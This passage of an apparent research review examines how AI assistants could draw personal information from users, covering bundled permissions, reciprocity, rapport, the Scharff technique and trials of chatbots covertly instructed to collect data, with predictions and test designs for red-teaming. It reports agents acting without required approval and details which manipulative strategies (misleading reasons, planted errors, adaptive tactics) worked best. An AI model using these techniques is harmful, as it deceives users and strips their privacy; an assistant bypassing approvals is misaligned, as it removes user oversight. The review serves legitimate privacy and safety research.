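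Users also have more control in some products than in others. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, tested five commercial agents in May and June 2026. ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode needed approval for every action that a permission covered, but its agent mode opened Gmail without letting the user approve or refuse. Claude had a setting called "Needs approval" but sometimes approved an action itself, such as creating an email draft. These tests came before the launch of Dots and Muse, and the products may have changed since.

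Counting an assistant's questions can therefore mislead, because a cautious assistant that asks for each item would look more intrusive than one that reads the whole mailbox and asks nothing. It is more informative to compare the items the assistant obtained, from any source, with those the task required.

### Booking a flight with five pieces of information

Suppose a user wants to book a domestic flight in the United States. The assistant needs the passenger's full name, date of birth and payment card. It also seeks the passenger's passport number and employer's name, which the booking doesn't require.

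| Method | Decisions for the user | How to withhold the passport number | What the assistant can obtain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for each item singly | Five | Decline that question | Up to five items |
| Ask for all five in one message | One reply, with room to omit items | Leave it out of the reply | Up to five items |
| Request one permission to use a stored profile | One | Refuse the whole permission | All five items, or none |
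| Use a mailbox the user connected earlier | None at the time | Disconnect the mailbox beforehand | Whatever the mailbox contains |

If an assistant asks only for a passport number, the user can easily wonder why a domestic flight requires it. If it asks for the number in a list of five items, three of which are obviously necessary, the other two seem to be needed for the same reason.

The size of the difference would depend on how many people notice that the item is unneeded. Suppose that half of users notice when the assistant asks for the passport number alone, and a fifth notice when it asks for five items together. At the sharing rates from Wu and colleagues (38% for users who notice and 78% for those who don't), 58% would give the number when asked for it alone and 70% when asked for all five items. The proportions who notice are invented, and both results are probably too high for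 a passport number, since participants withheld passport information in 54% of requests.

If a single permission covers every item, everyone who accepts discloses the passport number, so the disclosure rate equals the acceptance rate. If the request for the number put off so many people that fewer than 58% accepted, the assistant would obtain it less often than by asking separate questions. It would also fail to get the three items it needed from the people who refused.

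The evidence for bundling is thin. None of these studies compares the same sensitive item requested alone, among harmless items and in an all-or-nothing package, and none involves an assistant that participants already used for real tasks. Some evidence even points the other way, since Ilany-Tzur and Fink found that spreading a form's items over several pages increased disclosure. The best support comes from a tool for filling in forms and a small experiment on consent pop-ups, so I hold this prediction with less confidence than the earlier ones: **users will disclose an unneeded item more often when a single approval covers it together with the needed items than when they approve each item separately.**

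To test this, researchers could have consenting passport holders store the five items in a profile and then book a simulated flight. One group would approve or refuse the release of the whole profile at once, and another would decide on each item separately. A third would see all five items in one message and could leave out any of them, which would help separate the effect of making one decision from the difficulty of refusing. The software would record which items participants released but wouldn't send the items anywhere. Detecting a rise from 58% to 70% with 80% power would take about 250 people per group, and the analysis should include anyone who abandoned the booking. The prediction would be wrong if participants released the passport number no more often with a single approval than with separate approvals.

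## Reciprocity, rapport and indirect questions

People sometimes disclose things without much pressing. They may do so to repay a favour or a confidence, because the other person seems to understand them, or to correct a slightly wrong statement. Ordinary conversations with an assistant offer many openings for this, because the assistant helps before it asks for anything, is patient and friendly, and often makes assumptions about the user that the user corrects.

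### Chocolates and passwords

Melzer and Steffgen (2016), in *Social Engineering by Chocolate*, describe an experiment they ran with Christian Happ in three towns in Luxembourg. Seven student interviewers gave 1,208 people a two-minute survey about computer use, which included a request for their current password. Everyone received a small gift of chocolates, some at the start, some immediately before the password question and some at the end. The interviewers then revealed the purpose of the study and asked whether participants had told the truth about the password.

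The researchers analysed the 724 people who said they had answered truthfully. The last column below instead divides the same number of passwords by the total number of people in the group.

| When the chocolates came | People in the group | Said they were truthful | Of these, gave a password | Share of the whole group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the end | 426 | 255 | 76 (29.8%) | 17.8% |
| At the start | 407 | 258 | 103 (39.9%) | 25.3% |
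| Just before the question | 373 | 211 | 101 (47.9%) | 27.1% |

Melzer and Steffgen conclude that a gift increases disclosure and works best right before the request. The first conclusion holds up fairly well. In the regression, which adjusted for age and password habits, the gift just before the question had a clear effect (p < 0.001), though the effect of the early gift narrowly missed significance (p = 0.072). The second conclusion is weaker because, among the 724, the difference between these two gifts could be due to chance (p ≈ 0.08), and it almost disappears when the comparison includes everyone.

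The researchers didn't check whether the passwords were real. They also didn't ask participants whether they felt obliged to return the favour, so the chocolates may have worked by putting people in a good mood. However, the result agrees with the link that van der Kleij and colleagues found between reciprocation and disclosure.

The interviewers had described the survey as anonymous, which may have made sharing the password seem harmless. After asking for it, they said they needed personal details to prove that the interview had taken place. Few participants seem to have noticed that these details would undo the anonymity, since 88.4% gave their name and 83.1% their date of birth.

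An assistant's help is worth more than a box of chocolates, and it often comes just before the next question. But the chocolates were a surprise, whereas users come to an assistant for help and may be paying for it, so they have less reason to feel they owe anything in return.

### Computers that help or confide first

People seem to reciprocate with machines to some extent. Fogg (1997) found that users gave more help to a computer that had helped them earlier than to a different computer. They also worked longer and did better work. Fogg also found some evidence of retaliation, so an assistant whose help disappoints people might get less from them.

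Confidences can work in a similar way. In *Intimate Exchanges*, Moon (2000) had a computer ask consumers personal questions. People were more likely to reveal intimate information when the computer first disclosed facts about itself. The order of the questions also mattered, which fits the evidence on making small requests before large ones. The computer disclosed only technical facts, which were hardly confidences, but people still responded. This suggests that the form of an exchange can matter more than its content.

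*Knowing me, knowing you*, a pilot study with a human confidant, found a more limited effect. Some participants read personal information about the experimenter before answering six open questions online. They wrote significantly more about themselves than participants who went straight to the questions, but their answers were not significantly more intimate. The experimenter confided only once, which may have been too little to set up an exchange.

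### When no human is listening

Rapport and privacy can conflict. A warm listener encourages people to talk but can also judge them, and a machine might avoid this problem.

*Self Disclosure on Computer Forms* (Weisband and Kiesler, 1996) pooled 39 studies, published between 1969 and 1994, that compared computer forms with interviews or paper forms. On average, people disclosed more on a computer (d = 0.33). The effect was 0.62 relative to face-to-face interviews but only 0.20 relative to paper forms. If average disclosure were 50%, these effects would correspond to roughly 65% on a computer against 35% in an interview, and 55% on a computer against 45% on paper. Most of the advantage over interviews therefore seems to come from removing the interviewer, which a paper form also does.

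The effect was stronger for sensitive information (0.35) than for other information (0.16), as one would expect if people fear being judged. But the results varied a lot between studies, and removing six outliers reduced the overall effect to 0.21. The effect was also significantly smaller in studies from 1992 to 1994 than in those published up to 1982, where it was 0.63. Weisband and Kiesler suggest this may be because people had grown more familiar with computers. Their data offer little support for this, because the effect was no smaller among students, who presumably knew computers better, than among other adults.

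These studies compared different formats, so they can't isolate the effect of believing that no human is listening. Gratch, Lucas and colleagues isolated it in *It's Only a Computer* (2014) by giving every participant the same animated interviewer, which asked health-screening questions aloud. They told some participants that a computer controlled the interviewer and others that a person in another room did. Separately, they varied whether a computer or a person was really in control.

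Participants who believed they were talking to a computer reported being less afraid to disclose things and trying less hard to make a good impression. Whether a person or a computer was actually in control affected only how usable they found the system. If the belief is what matters, people may open up to an assistant because they think nobody is listening. They can be wrong about that, since Bekos and colleagues found chatbot platforms that leaked users' prompts to third-party trackers.

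The researchers recruited 239 people for the experiment but analysed only 154, largely because they excluded participants who failed to identify whether a computer or a person was supposed to be in control, so the comparison left out people who doubted what they had been told. Fear of disclosure is also only indirect evidence of how much people disclose. Pacific Standard's *I'd Never Admit That to My Doctor. But to a Computer?* covers a journal article by the same team that found people answered more openly when they thought only a computer was involved.

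However, some evidence suggests that making a chatbot seem more human can increase disclosure. *Estimating the Impact of "Humanizing" Customer Service Chatbots* (2021) reports a field experiment with an American clothing retailer whose chatbot bought used clothes from customers. The researchers randomly varied whether the chatbot used humour, paused before replying or showed signs of social presence. These features increased the share of customers who completed a sale. Descriptive evidence suggests that one reason was that customers were more willing to give the personal information the sale required. A human-like style also increased compliance in the foot-in-the-door experiment with a banking chatbot. If people opened up to machines only because machines seem unlike human judges, such features should have reduced disclosure.

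The two sets of findings may concern different kinds of information. People are rarely ashamed of their postal address, so a friendly manner can help a retailer obtain it with little interference from fear of judgement. That fear can discourage people from disclosing drug use or suicidal thoughts. An assistant may have both advantages, since it can be warm while users still believe that no person is reading.

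A friendly manner can also work against the requester. Customers of the more human-like chatbot were more sensitive to the amount of money it offered, possibly because they treated the exchange as a negotiation. Users of a very human-like assistant might likewise ask what they get in return for their data.

### A week of messages from a hidden language model

Romance-baiting scams rely heavily on rapport. The fraudster spends weeks or months befriending the target before proposing a fraudulent investment. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with 145 people who had worked in such operations, most of them survivors of human trafficking. In one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87% of the staff worked on making contact and building trust.

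Small talk is also a way to collect data. A survivor said that workers had to learn a target's name, age, job, city, family background, hobbies, daily schedule and investment experience within the first few conversations. Managers then decided whether the target was worth more time. Any new friend might ask about many of these details.

All 34 insiders interviewed from late 2024 onwards said workers used ChatGPT every day, mainly to translate, polish and draft messages. None reported that a language model ran the whole trust-building stage on its own. Insiders said trafficked labour was still cheaper, although that may have changed since.

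To see whether a model could do this work, Gressel and colleagues asked 22 volunteers to exchange text messages with two partners for at least 15 minutes a day over seven days. Participants thought both partners were people, but one was a language model. Both followed the same general plan for building a platonic friendship. On the last day, each partner tried to persuade the participant to install a harmless app.

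Participants trusted the model more than the human partner overall (p = 0.007). The difference was clearest for emotional trust (p = 0.004) and was not statistically significant for reliability (p = 0.076). The model persuaded 46% of participants to install its app, compared with 18% for the human partner.

Those percentages represent about 10 people and 4 people. Because every participant had both partners, an exact test would find the gap significant only if everyone who installed the human's app had also installed the model's. The partners also recommended different apps, a puzzle game for the human and a productivity tool for the model, and gave different reasons. The result is a good sign that a model can match an inexperienced human at this task, but weaker evidence that it does better.

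It is also unclear why people trusted the model more. Several participants described it as a good listener. Some of the extra trust may have come from more conversation, since participants sent the model 70% to 80% of their messages and it was available for most of the day, while the human partners were university staff who messaged participants as part of their job. The staff had received six hours of training and were probably less skilled than experienced fraudsters.

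The experiment's main limitation as evidence about trusted assistants is that participants believed they had made a human friend. If they had known it was an AI, they might have been more guarded, or more open because it couldn't judge them. The experiment also measured whether people installed an app, not what they disclosed. It does show that a model can sustain rapport for a week, which would have been difficult for earlier chatbots.

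Rapport is hard to recognise as a technique because each message looks kind. Gressel and colleagues ran three commercial moderation tools on 250 simulated romance-baiting conversations that stopped before any request for money, and the tools correctly flagged none.

### The Scharff technique

Hanns Scharff questioned captured Allied airmen for the German air force during the Second World War and became known for obtaining information without threats. CREST explains that he began from the prisoner's point of view, expecting a prisoner to say little, try to work out what Scharff wanted in order to hold it back, and see no point in hiding what Scharff already knew.

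Researchers have broken his approach into five parts. The interviewer is friendly, doesn't press for answers, and begins by recounting what is already known. The interviewer then makes claims that the other person can confirm or deny, instead of asking questions, and treats anything new as unimportant or familiar.

In laboratory tests, participants receive details of a planned terrorist attack and play sources who need help from the police but sympathise with the group planning it. This gives them a reason to reveal neither too much nor too little. Researchers usually compare the Scharff technique with the "direct approach", a mixture of open and specific questions, and count how many facts each source reveals that the interviewer didn't already have.

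In the first test of the Scharff technique, *Eliciting intelligence from sources*, Granhag, Montecinos and Oleszkiewicz (2015) interviewed 93 participants using the technique, open questions or specific questions. The amount of new information did not differ between the three methods, but the Scharff technique made it harder for sources to tell what the interviewer wanted to learn.

Later versions of the Scharff technique did better. In all three experiments in Oleszkiewicz's thesis, *Eliciting human intelligence* (2016), which had 60, 119 and 200 participants, a version of the technique produced more new information than the direct approach. In the largest experiment, the advantage was greatest with less cooperative sources. In the second, claims that contained the correct detail drew out more information than a mixture of correct and incorrect claims. Making deliberate mistakes so that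 people will correct them may therefore be less effective than getting the details right, contrary to popular advice.

*Eliciting Information from Sources and Suspects* (May, 2017) includes an experiment in which 93 sources each had 24 pieces of information, 12 of which the interviewer already knew. Two versions of the Scharff technique differed only in whether an open question came before or after the claims.

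| Interview | New facts revealed | New facts sources thought they had revealed |
|---|---|---|
| Scharff, open question first | 4.00 | 3.22 |
| Scharff, claims first | 4.50 | 3.20 |
| Direct approach | 1.84 | 4.39 |

Both versions produced more than twice as much new information as the direct approach. These differences are very large for this field (Cohen's d of about 1.2 and 1.4).

The Scharff technique works partly by changing what people talk about. A source who wants to seem helpful can repeat what the police probably know. Once the interviewer has recited those facts, the source has to offer something else. *Eliciting intelligence from sources informed about counter-interrogation strategies* (Rantamäki, Antfolk and colleagues, 2020) found in an experiment with 120 sources that they gave an average of 2.18 already-known facts under the direct approach and 1.08 under the Scharff technique.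 Some of the gain in new information may therefore come from steering people rather than making them more talkative.

Luke (2020), in *A meta-analytic review of experimental tests of the interrogation technique*, concluded that the technique elicits more new information and leads people to underestimate how much they have revealed. Luke also calls for measures closer to practical outcomes. That seems right, since the sources were mostly protecting invented facts about an invented group, and nothing bad could happen to them if they said too much. Much of the evidence also comes from one overlapping group of researchers.

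### What people think they gave away

In May's experiment, about two-thirds of the sources interviewed with the Scharff technique underestimated how much new information they had given, while 87% of those asked direct questions overestimated it.

This matters for any check that relies on users' reports. Suppose a company tests two assistants by asking users how much each one learned about them. If users made the same errors as the sources, they would report 4.4 facts for the assistant that asked direct questions and 3.2 for the one that didn't, although the second had learned more than twice as much. The company would wrongly conclude that the second assistant was more discreet. Complaints would also be misleading, because people rarely complain about a disclosure they haven't noticed.

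Sources can make these errors even if they remember everything they said, because estimating how much new information they gave also requires judging what the interviewer knew beforehand. In each interview, the interviewer tried to obtain three specific facts. Sources in the Scharff groups wrongly believed that the interviewer already had about two of them, while sources who faced direct questions almost never made this mistake. A user may therefore reread a whole chat and still underestimate what the assistant learned.

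May and Granhag (2016), in *Using the Scharff-technique to elicit information*, compared interviewers who announced that they already knew most of the important facts with interviewers who began to recount some. Sources thought the interviewers who recounted facts knew more, and in a separate experiment sources searched less actively for gaps in such an interviewer's knowledge. An assistant that mentions remembered details in passing resembles these interviewers.

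Knowing about the problem may not be enough to avoid it. Rantamäki and colleagues told half of their sources to consider what the interviewer already knew and offer only that. These sources averaged 1.62 already-known facts, compared with 1.65 for the others. The instruction was brief, so proper training might do more.

A sounder check would compare the transcript with a record of the information the assistant already had, and test whether the new details are true. *Comparing the performance of a large language model and naive human interviewers* shows one way to test the details. Children answered questions about a staged event they had watched on video. Because the researchers knew what the video contained, they could sort each detail into correct, incorrect or invented.

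### When an assistant assumes something about the user

An assistant can produce some of the same effects without planning to. A user who asks about mortgages might get an answer that assumes a regular salary, and reply that they have been self-employed since March. The assistant has learned something about their income without asking, so counting its questions would miss the disclosure. If the assistant also remembers earlier chats, it can begin with accurate details about the user, as Scharff did with prisoners.

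Scharff's prisoners and the participants who played sources were trying to hold something back, but most users of an assistant want it to understand their situation and would answer a direct question if it seemed relevant. Since the Scharff technique had its greatest advantage with less cooperative sources, it may not get ordinary users to disclose much more. It could still get them to say more about debts, illnesses and other subjects they would rather avoid.

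The misjudgement seems more likely to transfer. It depends on uncertainty about what the other party knows, and users are often in the dark about that. ChatGPT created nearly all of the memory entries in the study of European users without being asked, so many people probably couldn't list what it knows about them. The prediction is that **users will underestimate how much new information they gave an assistant more often when it made statements for them to confirm or correct than when it asked direct questions.**

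Researchers could test this by having consenting participants plan a move to a new city with an assistant that already knows some facts about them. The assistant would try to learn the same eight additional facts from everyone, using direct questions in one group and statements in the other. Afterwards, participants would mark on a checklist which facts the assistant had learned from them during the conversation. The researchers would compare the checklist with the transcript and with answers participants had given in advance. The additional facts should be ones that nearly everyone supplies, such as household size, because people who disclose nothing can't underestimate how much they disclosed.

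The study would need about 165 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 30% to 45% in the share of participants who underestimate. This target is cautious because the gap in May's experiment was more than 50 percentage points. The prediction would be wrong if a study of that size found that participants underestimated at least as often after direct questions.

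## Trials of chatbots instructed to collect personal information

The predictions so far draw mostly on experiments with human callers, web forms and robots. In two randomised trials closer to the case of an AI assistant, researchers told chatbots to collect personal information and then counted what people disclosed. Zhan and colleagues counted personal information of any kind, while Zhang and colleagues also had chatbots pursue particular types.

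### Twelve chatbots and 502 people

Zhan and colleagues wrote four sets of instructions and ran each on three language models, two small and one large. The benign chatbot had only default instructions. The direct chatbot had to ask for personal information in every exchange. The user-benefit chatbot had to deal with the user's request before asking. The reciprocal chatbot had to do this too, and also to show empathy, tell short stories about other people's experiences, avoid judgement and promise confidentiality.

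Participants came from Prolific, a website that recruits people for paid research. They knew only that the study concerned their experience with a chatbot, and they could talk about anything. Afterwards they filled in a survey, learned the study's real purpose and could withdraw their data. Of the 600 people who finished, the researchers excluded 98 for inattention, careless survey answers or barely talking to the chatbot. This left 40 to 45 participants for each of the twelve chatbots.

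| Instructions | Personal information obtained | Trust compared with the benign chatbot | Conversations in which users showed discomfort | People with verified false answers (of 40) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | Least | – | Not reported | 3 |
| Direct | Most | Lower | 33.6% | 16 |
| User-benefit | Most | Lower | 19% | 17 |
| Reciprocal | In between | No clear difference | None reported | 4 |

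The direct and user-benefit chatbots did not differ significantly in how much they obtained. All the other differences in that column were significant (p < 0.001). The researchers had expected the user-benefit chatbot to collect the most.

The benign chatbot seldom asked for personal data, so comparing the others with it does not separate the effect of asking from the effect of persuasion. The direct chatbot is a better baseline for persuasion because it asked without a special technique. All three collecting chatbots asked about equally often, but helping first did not increase disclosure and adding empathy reduced it. Asking alone therefore seems enough to explain the whole increase in disclosure over the benign chatbot.

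The direct chatbot helped before asking in 54.1% of its conversations without being instructed to, which weakens the comparison with the user-benefit chatbot. Helping first may still have made the questions easier to accept. With about 125 people in each group, chance is unlikely to explain the difference in discomfort (33.6% versus 19%).

People most often disclosed their age, hobbies and country, followed by their gender, nationality and job title. They gave health and income details less often, though it is unclear whether they withheld them or the chatbots asked for them less. Prolific already had several of the common items on record, and every participant had completed at least 500 tasks on the site. They were used to telling researchers their age and country, so they may have disclosed these partly out of habit, as people did with optional fields on web forms.

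The large model obtained more personal information than either small one, and users were more likely to feel that it asked for too much. It often asked several questions in one message, which some users objected to. One small model tended to stop asking after two or three exchanges if the user replied with a question. Part of the difference in how much the models obtained therefore comes from how much they asked.

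### More items or truer answers

Zhan and colleagues write in their abstract that strategies based on the social side of privacy, meaning the reciprocal chatbot, were the most effective. But by raw count, the reciprocal chatbot obtained less personal information than the other two chatbots instructed to collect it. Later in the paper, they write that it drew out less data but more truthful data, which fits the results better.

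There is fairly good evidence that users gave the reciprocal chatbot more truthful answers. In the survey, users of the direct and user-benefit chatbots were significantly more likely than users of the reciprocal one to admit giving false or incomplete details. The verified cases, which split 16 to 4 between the direct and reciprocal chatbots, also support this. A split that uneven would be unusual if both chatbots had been equally likely to produce such cases (p ≈ 0.01).

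However, the verified cases don't show how often people lied. The researchers could catch a false answer only if it concerned something Prolific also recorded or was obviously invented. Users of the benign chatbot, and to a lesser extent the reciprocal one, gave few details that could be checked, so there were fewer chances to catch false answers.

It is also unclear which chatbot obtained the largest number of true items, because the published counts include false ones. Suppose the direct chatbot obtained ten items from a typical user and the reciprocal chatbot obtained six, and all six were true. The direct chatbot would still have obtained more true items unless at least four of its ten were false.

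The reciprocal chatbot's main advantage may have been that it did not arouse suspicion. Users found its questions roughly as relevant and justified as the benign chatbot's. This fits a study in which Shi and colleagues showed people examples of manipulative chatbot behaviour. Unprompted personal questions often alarmed participants, but many overlooked manipulation that resembled a chatbot's usual friendliness. An unsuspicious user reveals little more in a single session than a suspicious one who answers anyway, but could reveal much more over several weeks because they are more likely to come back.

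The trial can't show which part of the reciprocal instructions made people comfortable. The promise of confidentiality might have mattered as much as the empathy. The borrowed stories were probably the weakest part, because a few users called them inauthentic or unnecessary. *From Small Talk to Rapport* (2026) describes a similar reaction to a robot that talked about its supposed conversations with other people. One participant felt it was trying to trick them into talking, and another seemed more curious about the robot itself. In Moon's experiment, a computer that disclosed technical facts about itself got people to reciprocate, so true statements about the machine may work better than an imitation of human experience.

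### A web form for comparison

Zhan and colleagues recruited another 50 people and offered them an optional form before a promised chat. The form asked for details such as age, religion and income in return for a more personalised experience. Only 12 (24%) gave any information. By comparison, when the chatbots used the large model, 39 of 40 people (97.5%) disclosed something to the user-benefit chatbot and 40 of 43 (93%) did so to the reciprocal chatbot.

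The gap is too wide to be due to chance, but the comparison favours the chatbots in several ways. The researchers chose the two chatbots that had collected the most personal information, and they recruited the form group separately instead of assigning people at random. Participants could skip the whole form with one click, whereas the chatbot analysis left out people who barely talked to the chatbots. Chatbot users could also count as having disclosed something if they only mentioned a hobby in passing.

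Another of their comparisons is misleading because it uses different measures for the form and the chatbots. The 6% for the form is the share of people who completed every field, while the 84% and 88% for the two chatbots are the average shares of personal questions that users answered. Someone who filled in 14 of the form's 15 fields would be left out of the 6%, but would score 93% by the measure used for the chatbots.

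People gave false details on the form too. All three who completed it did, as did one of the nine who completed part of it. That leaves 8 of 50 people (16%) who gave only accurate demographic details.

The design of this form may have affected disclosure as much as the use of a form instead of a conversation. Zhan and colleagues first asked people whether they wanted to provide any data at all. Preibusch and colleagues went straight to the questions, and most of their participants filled in an optional field for their date of birth. Adam and Benlian provide better evidence that conversation itself increases disclosure, although only for email addresses.

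### Pursuing a particular type of information

Zhang and colleagues ran their trial in Chinese with 84 people, mostly university students, who each had nine conversations about study, work or everyday life. The chatbot tried to obtain one of six types of information, such as financial or medical details, in the targeted conditions, and personal information in general in the others.

All seven chatbots in the trial were instructed to pursue a hidden aim without seeming intrusive. Six of them also used strategies for drawing out information.

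| What the chatbot did | Targeted conversations that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Pursued its hidden aim with no added strategy | 32.7% |
| Made wrong statements for the user to correct | 46.2% |
| Moved from harmless topics to sensitive ones | 49.5% |
| Appealed to what other people do | 53.5% |
| Switched between strategies at random | 56.8% |
| Used misleading reasons or scenarios | 63.3% |
| Chose a strategy to suit the user | 73.3% |

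A conversation counted as successful if the user gave at least one item of the targeted type. This is a looser test than targeted disclosure, which requires one specific fact. A chatbot instructed to collect financial information could succeed by learning the user's rent, even if a fraudster would have wanted the account number.

The size of the improvement depends on which numbers one compares. Zhang and colleagues emphasise a 205.4% increase, from 20.2% of conversations without a strategy to 61.7% with one. But their results for individual strategies use a baseline of 32.7%, and the six strategies average 57.1%, an increase of 75%. Both comparisons appear to measure the same thing, so it is unclear why they differ.

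The abstract also reports a 54.8% success rate for covert questioning without a strategy. This is the share of those conversations that produced any personal information, whether or not it was the type the chatbot was trying to collect, and it is not the baseline for the 205.4% increase.

The results for appeals to what other people do are also inconsistent. This strategy reportedly succeeded in 53.5% of targeted conversations but obtained an average of 0.31 targeted items per conversation. If 53.5% of conversations produced at least one item, the average must be at least 0.535. Either one of the numbers is wrong or the two are measured in different units.

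The groups were also small. The trial had seven versions of the chatbot in each of two settings, so an even split would put only six people in each group. One participant could then change a group's success rate by up to 17 percentage points, and the least forthcoming disclosed at only 12.9% of the rate of the most forthcoming. The statistical test of the strategies has 244 residual degrees of freedom, a measure of how many independent observations remain for estimating random variation. That is far more than the number of participants, so the test seems to treat repeated conversations with the same person as independent, which exaggerates the certainty of its results. The adaptive chatbot probably did better than the baseline, but its lead over the other strategies is much less certain.

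The effect of targeting depended on the type of information. Chatbots that targeted authenticating information, meaning details that help to prove who someone is, obtained some in 43.7% of conversations, while chatbots with no particular target obtained none. For lifestyle information, the rates were much closer, at 98.4% and 89.0%. The sensitivity of the item therefore still matters when a chatbot asks, as it did in the calls to students at Irvine. But 43.7% is far higher than the 1 in 58 students who gave those callers a social security number. Authenticating information also includes less sensitive details, such as phone numbers, which may account for much of the gap.

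Two of the published conversations illustrate this difference. A student who wanted help with exam revision gave a phone number after the chatbot offered to send reminders. Another participant refused to give a work password because company policy forbade it, and the chatbot stopped asking. Knowing a firm rule beforehand was apparently enough for this participant to refuse a request that came with a plausible reason.

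The evidence does not firmly support either of the researchers' conclusions, that users failed to notice the manipulation and that it works equally well with small models. The evidence on detection comes mainly from ratings of trust, usability and effort, and from comments about the chatbots' manner. The adaptive chatbot was rated no worse than the baseline for trust and usability, but the baseline had the same hidden aim, and the trial included no chatbot without one. The smaller models helped to choose and plan strategies, but GPT-4o wrote every reply. In the trial by Zhan and colleagues, small models held the conversations but obtained less personal information than the large one.

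Zhang and colleagues did not check whether the answers were true, although participants said afterwards that they had given genuine information. In *On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks* (2024), researchers gave participants sensitive information about an invented company before AI callers phoned them, which let the researchers check every answer. However, participants have less reason to protect an invented company than their own bank account.

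The results of the two trials seem to conflict. In the larger trial, using a strategy obtained no more information than asking directly. In the smaller one, every strategy appeared to help. The different baselines could explain this, because the baseline chatbot in the larger trial asked openly in every exchange, while the one in the smaller trial had to hide that it was seeking information. Some strategies may have helped by giving the chatbot a natural occasion to ask. A trial that recorded how often each chatbot requested each item, and how often users answered truthfully, could separate the effect of asking more often from the effect of the strategy on users' answers.

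### Payment, older models and short acquaintance

Both teams paid their participants, which gave people a reason to keep talking to a chatbot they disliked. Outside a study, someone who felt interrogated could close the window, so the direct chatbot would probably lose more users than the reciprocal one. Participants may also have trusted the university running the study. Zhan and colleagues point out that people reacted very differently to different chatbots in the same study, and that many gave false answers even though Prolific already held the correct ones. These observations give good reason to trust the comparisons between chatbots, but not the exact disclosure rates.

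The models date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones can hold a more natural conversation. The larger model's advantage suggests that capability helps a chatbot collect information. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) found AI more persuasive than skilled human persuaders, but this support is indirect because changing someone's mind is different from getting them to reveal a secret. Newer models may also be more likely to refuse instructions to collect personal data, in which case the trials could overstate how much these models would collect.

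*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) reports nine studies with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. The studies measured changes in beliefs and behaviour concerning public policy, finance and health, so they provide little evidence about disclosure. However, they measured how often a model used manipulative cues separately from how much participants changed. The same approach would also help to distinguish how often a chatbot asks for personal information from how often it persuades people to disclose it. *The Anatomy of Conversational Scams* (2026) analyses 18,648 scam conversations, but a language model played the victim in all of them, so they provide no direct evidence of how people would respond.

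Neither trial used an assistant that participants already trusted, which is the most important gap in this evidence for predicting what people would tell one. Zhan and colleagues gave people a single session with an unfamiliar chatbot, and the nine conversations in the other trial took place within one study rather than an established relationship. Participants in the larger trial said they would be about as willing to give the same information to well-known commercial chatbots such as ChatGPT, but people often predict their own disclosures badly. The week-long experiment by Gressel and colleagues allowed a relationship to develop, but its participants thought they were talking to a person.

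*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest evidence on repeated use. In the study, 992 people talked to a chatbot about personal relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One group's chatbot remembered earlier conversations, another's had the participant's survey answers, and the third's had no personal information. None of the chatbots were instructed to collect data.

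Disclosures per conversation increased in all three groups, by about 0.16 each day without memory and 0.25 with it. The difference in growth was statistically significant (p = 0.011), but the researchers had not planned this analysis and did not correct it for the number of tests they ran. Over the whole study, participants averaged 3.34 disclosures per conversation with memory and 3.04 without any personalisation, a difference that was just short of significance (p = 0.052). Familiarity therefore seems to make people somewhat more open, while memory adds at most a little over five days.

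Memory may matter more over a longer period. In *Disclosure Begets Disclosure*, Kaneko, Arai and Baldwin (2026) simulated 80 sessions between an ordinary support assistant and each of 300 artificial users, whose personal details came from US census data. By the later sessions, a model could correctly infer more about the user from the record of an assistant that consulted its memory, even though that assistant asked fewer open questions than one without memory. More than a third of its replies contained or assumed something from an earlier session, and users often confirmed it.

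The simulated users were language models, so they can't show how reluctant a real person would be. The researchers also ran a pilot with eight people and told them not to state their personal details. For all eight, the assistant's record revealed more new details during the periods with memory than during those without. This result is unlikely to be chance (p ≈ 0.008 in a simple test), but it gives little indication of the size of the effect. An assistant with both a long memory and a hidden instruction to collect information might obtain more than an assistant with only one of them, but none of these trials combined the two.

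### How the five predictions hold up

None of the trials tests any of the predictions in full, and only one prediction has even a partial test.

| Prediction | Status |
|---|---|
| A stated reason adds less when the requested item fits the assistant's task | Untested |
| Users disclose more when an assistant presents an outside document's request as its own | Untested |
| Users disclose a sensitive item more often after milder personal questions | Weak, partial support |
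| Users release an unneeded item more often with one approval than with separate approvals | Untested |
| Users underestimate what they gave away more often after statements than after direct questions | Untested |

Some evidence supports the first prediction, on reasons and fit. One user who asked the user-benefit chatbot about changing jobs complained that it asked for their name and age, when they had expected questions about their skills. Users rated the direct and user-benefit chatbots' questions as less relevant than the reciprocal chatbot's, and gave those two chatbots more false answers. In the targeted trial, chatbots obtained an average of 0.89 targeted items in conversations about study, 0.76 in those about work and 0.54 in those about everyday life. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the information comes up more naturally in some tasks than in others.

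The success of misleading reasons also suggests that an explanation can help a chatbot obtain an item that would otherwise seem out of place, such as the student's phone number. This supports at most half of the prediction. To test the other half, researchers would have to request an item that already fits the task, both with and without a reason.

No evidence supports or contradicts the prediction about outside documents. In both trials, the researchers gave the chatbots their aims directly, so none of the chatbots repeated a request from an email or web page.

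The strategy of moving from harmless topics to sensitive ones is a partial test of the foot-in-the-door prediction. It succeeded in 49.5% of targeted conversations, compared with 32.7% for the baseline. However, a harmless topic does not necessarily involve a personal question, and the strategy may have helped only because it brought the conversation to the right subject. With perhaps six people in each group, even the direction of the effect is uncertain.

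The closest comparison for bundling is between the user-benefit and direct chatbots. Putting help and a request in the same reply did not increase disclosure, although the direct chatbot also gave unprompted help, which blurred the contrast. The large model tended to ask several questions at once, which is closer to a mixed form, and it obtained more information. But it differed from the small models in other ways, and its users could still choose which questions to answer. Most people refused the optional form, which let them decline everything with one click. This matters for designing a test, because a single approval may increase disclosure only if users lose something by refusing it.

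The evidence on indirect questions covers how much people disclose, but not how well they judge how much they have disclosed. Wrong statements drew out more information than the baseline but less than every other strategy, which agrees with Oleszkiewicz's finding that accurate claims draw out more than a mixture of accurate and inaccurate ones. Kaneko and colleagues found that removing the assistant's references to personal details reduced what simulated users later disclosed, so statements seem to draw out information in ordinary conversations too.

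Akbulut and colleagues come closest to testing whether people misjudge how much they disclose. Disclosures grew faster in the group whose chatbot had memory, but those participants did not report disclosing more than the others. They may have failed to notice the difference, but the questionnaires asked about the depth and intimacy of the conversations, and a few extra facts need not make a conversation feel more intimate. Zhang and colleagues could have tested the prediction more directly by asking participants at the end which facts the chatbot had collected from them.

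## Designing red-team tests for elicitation

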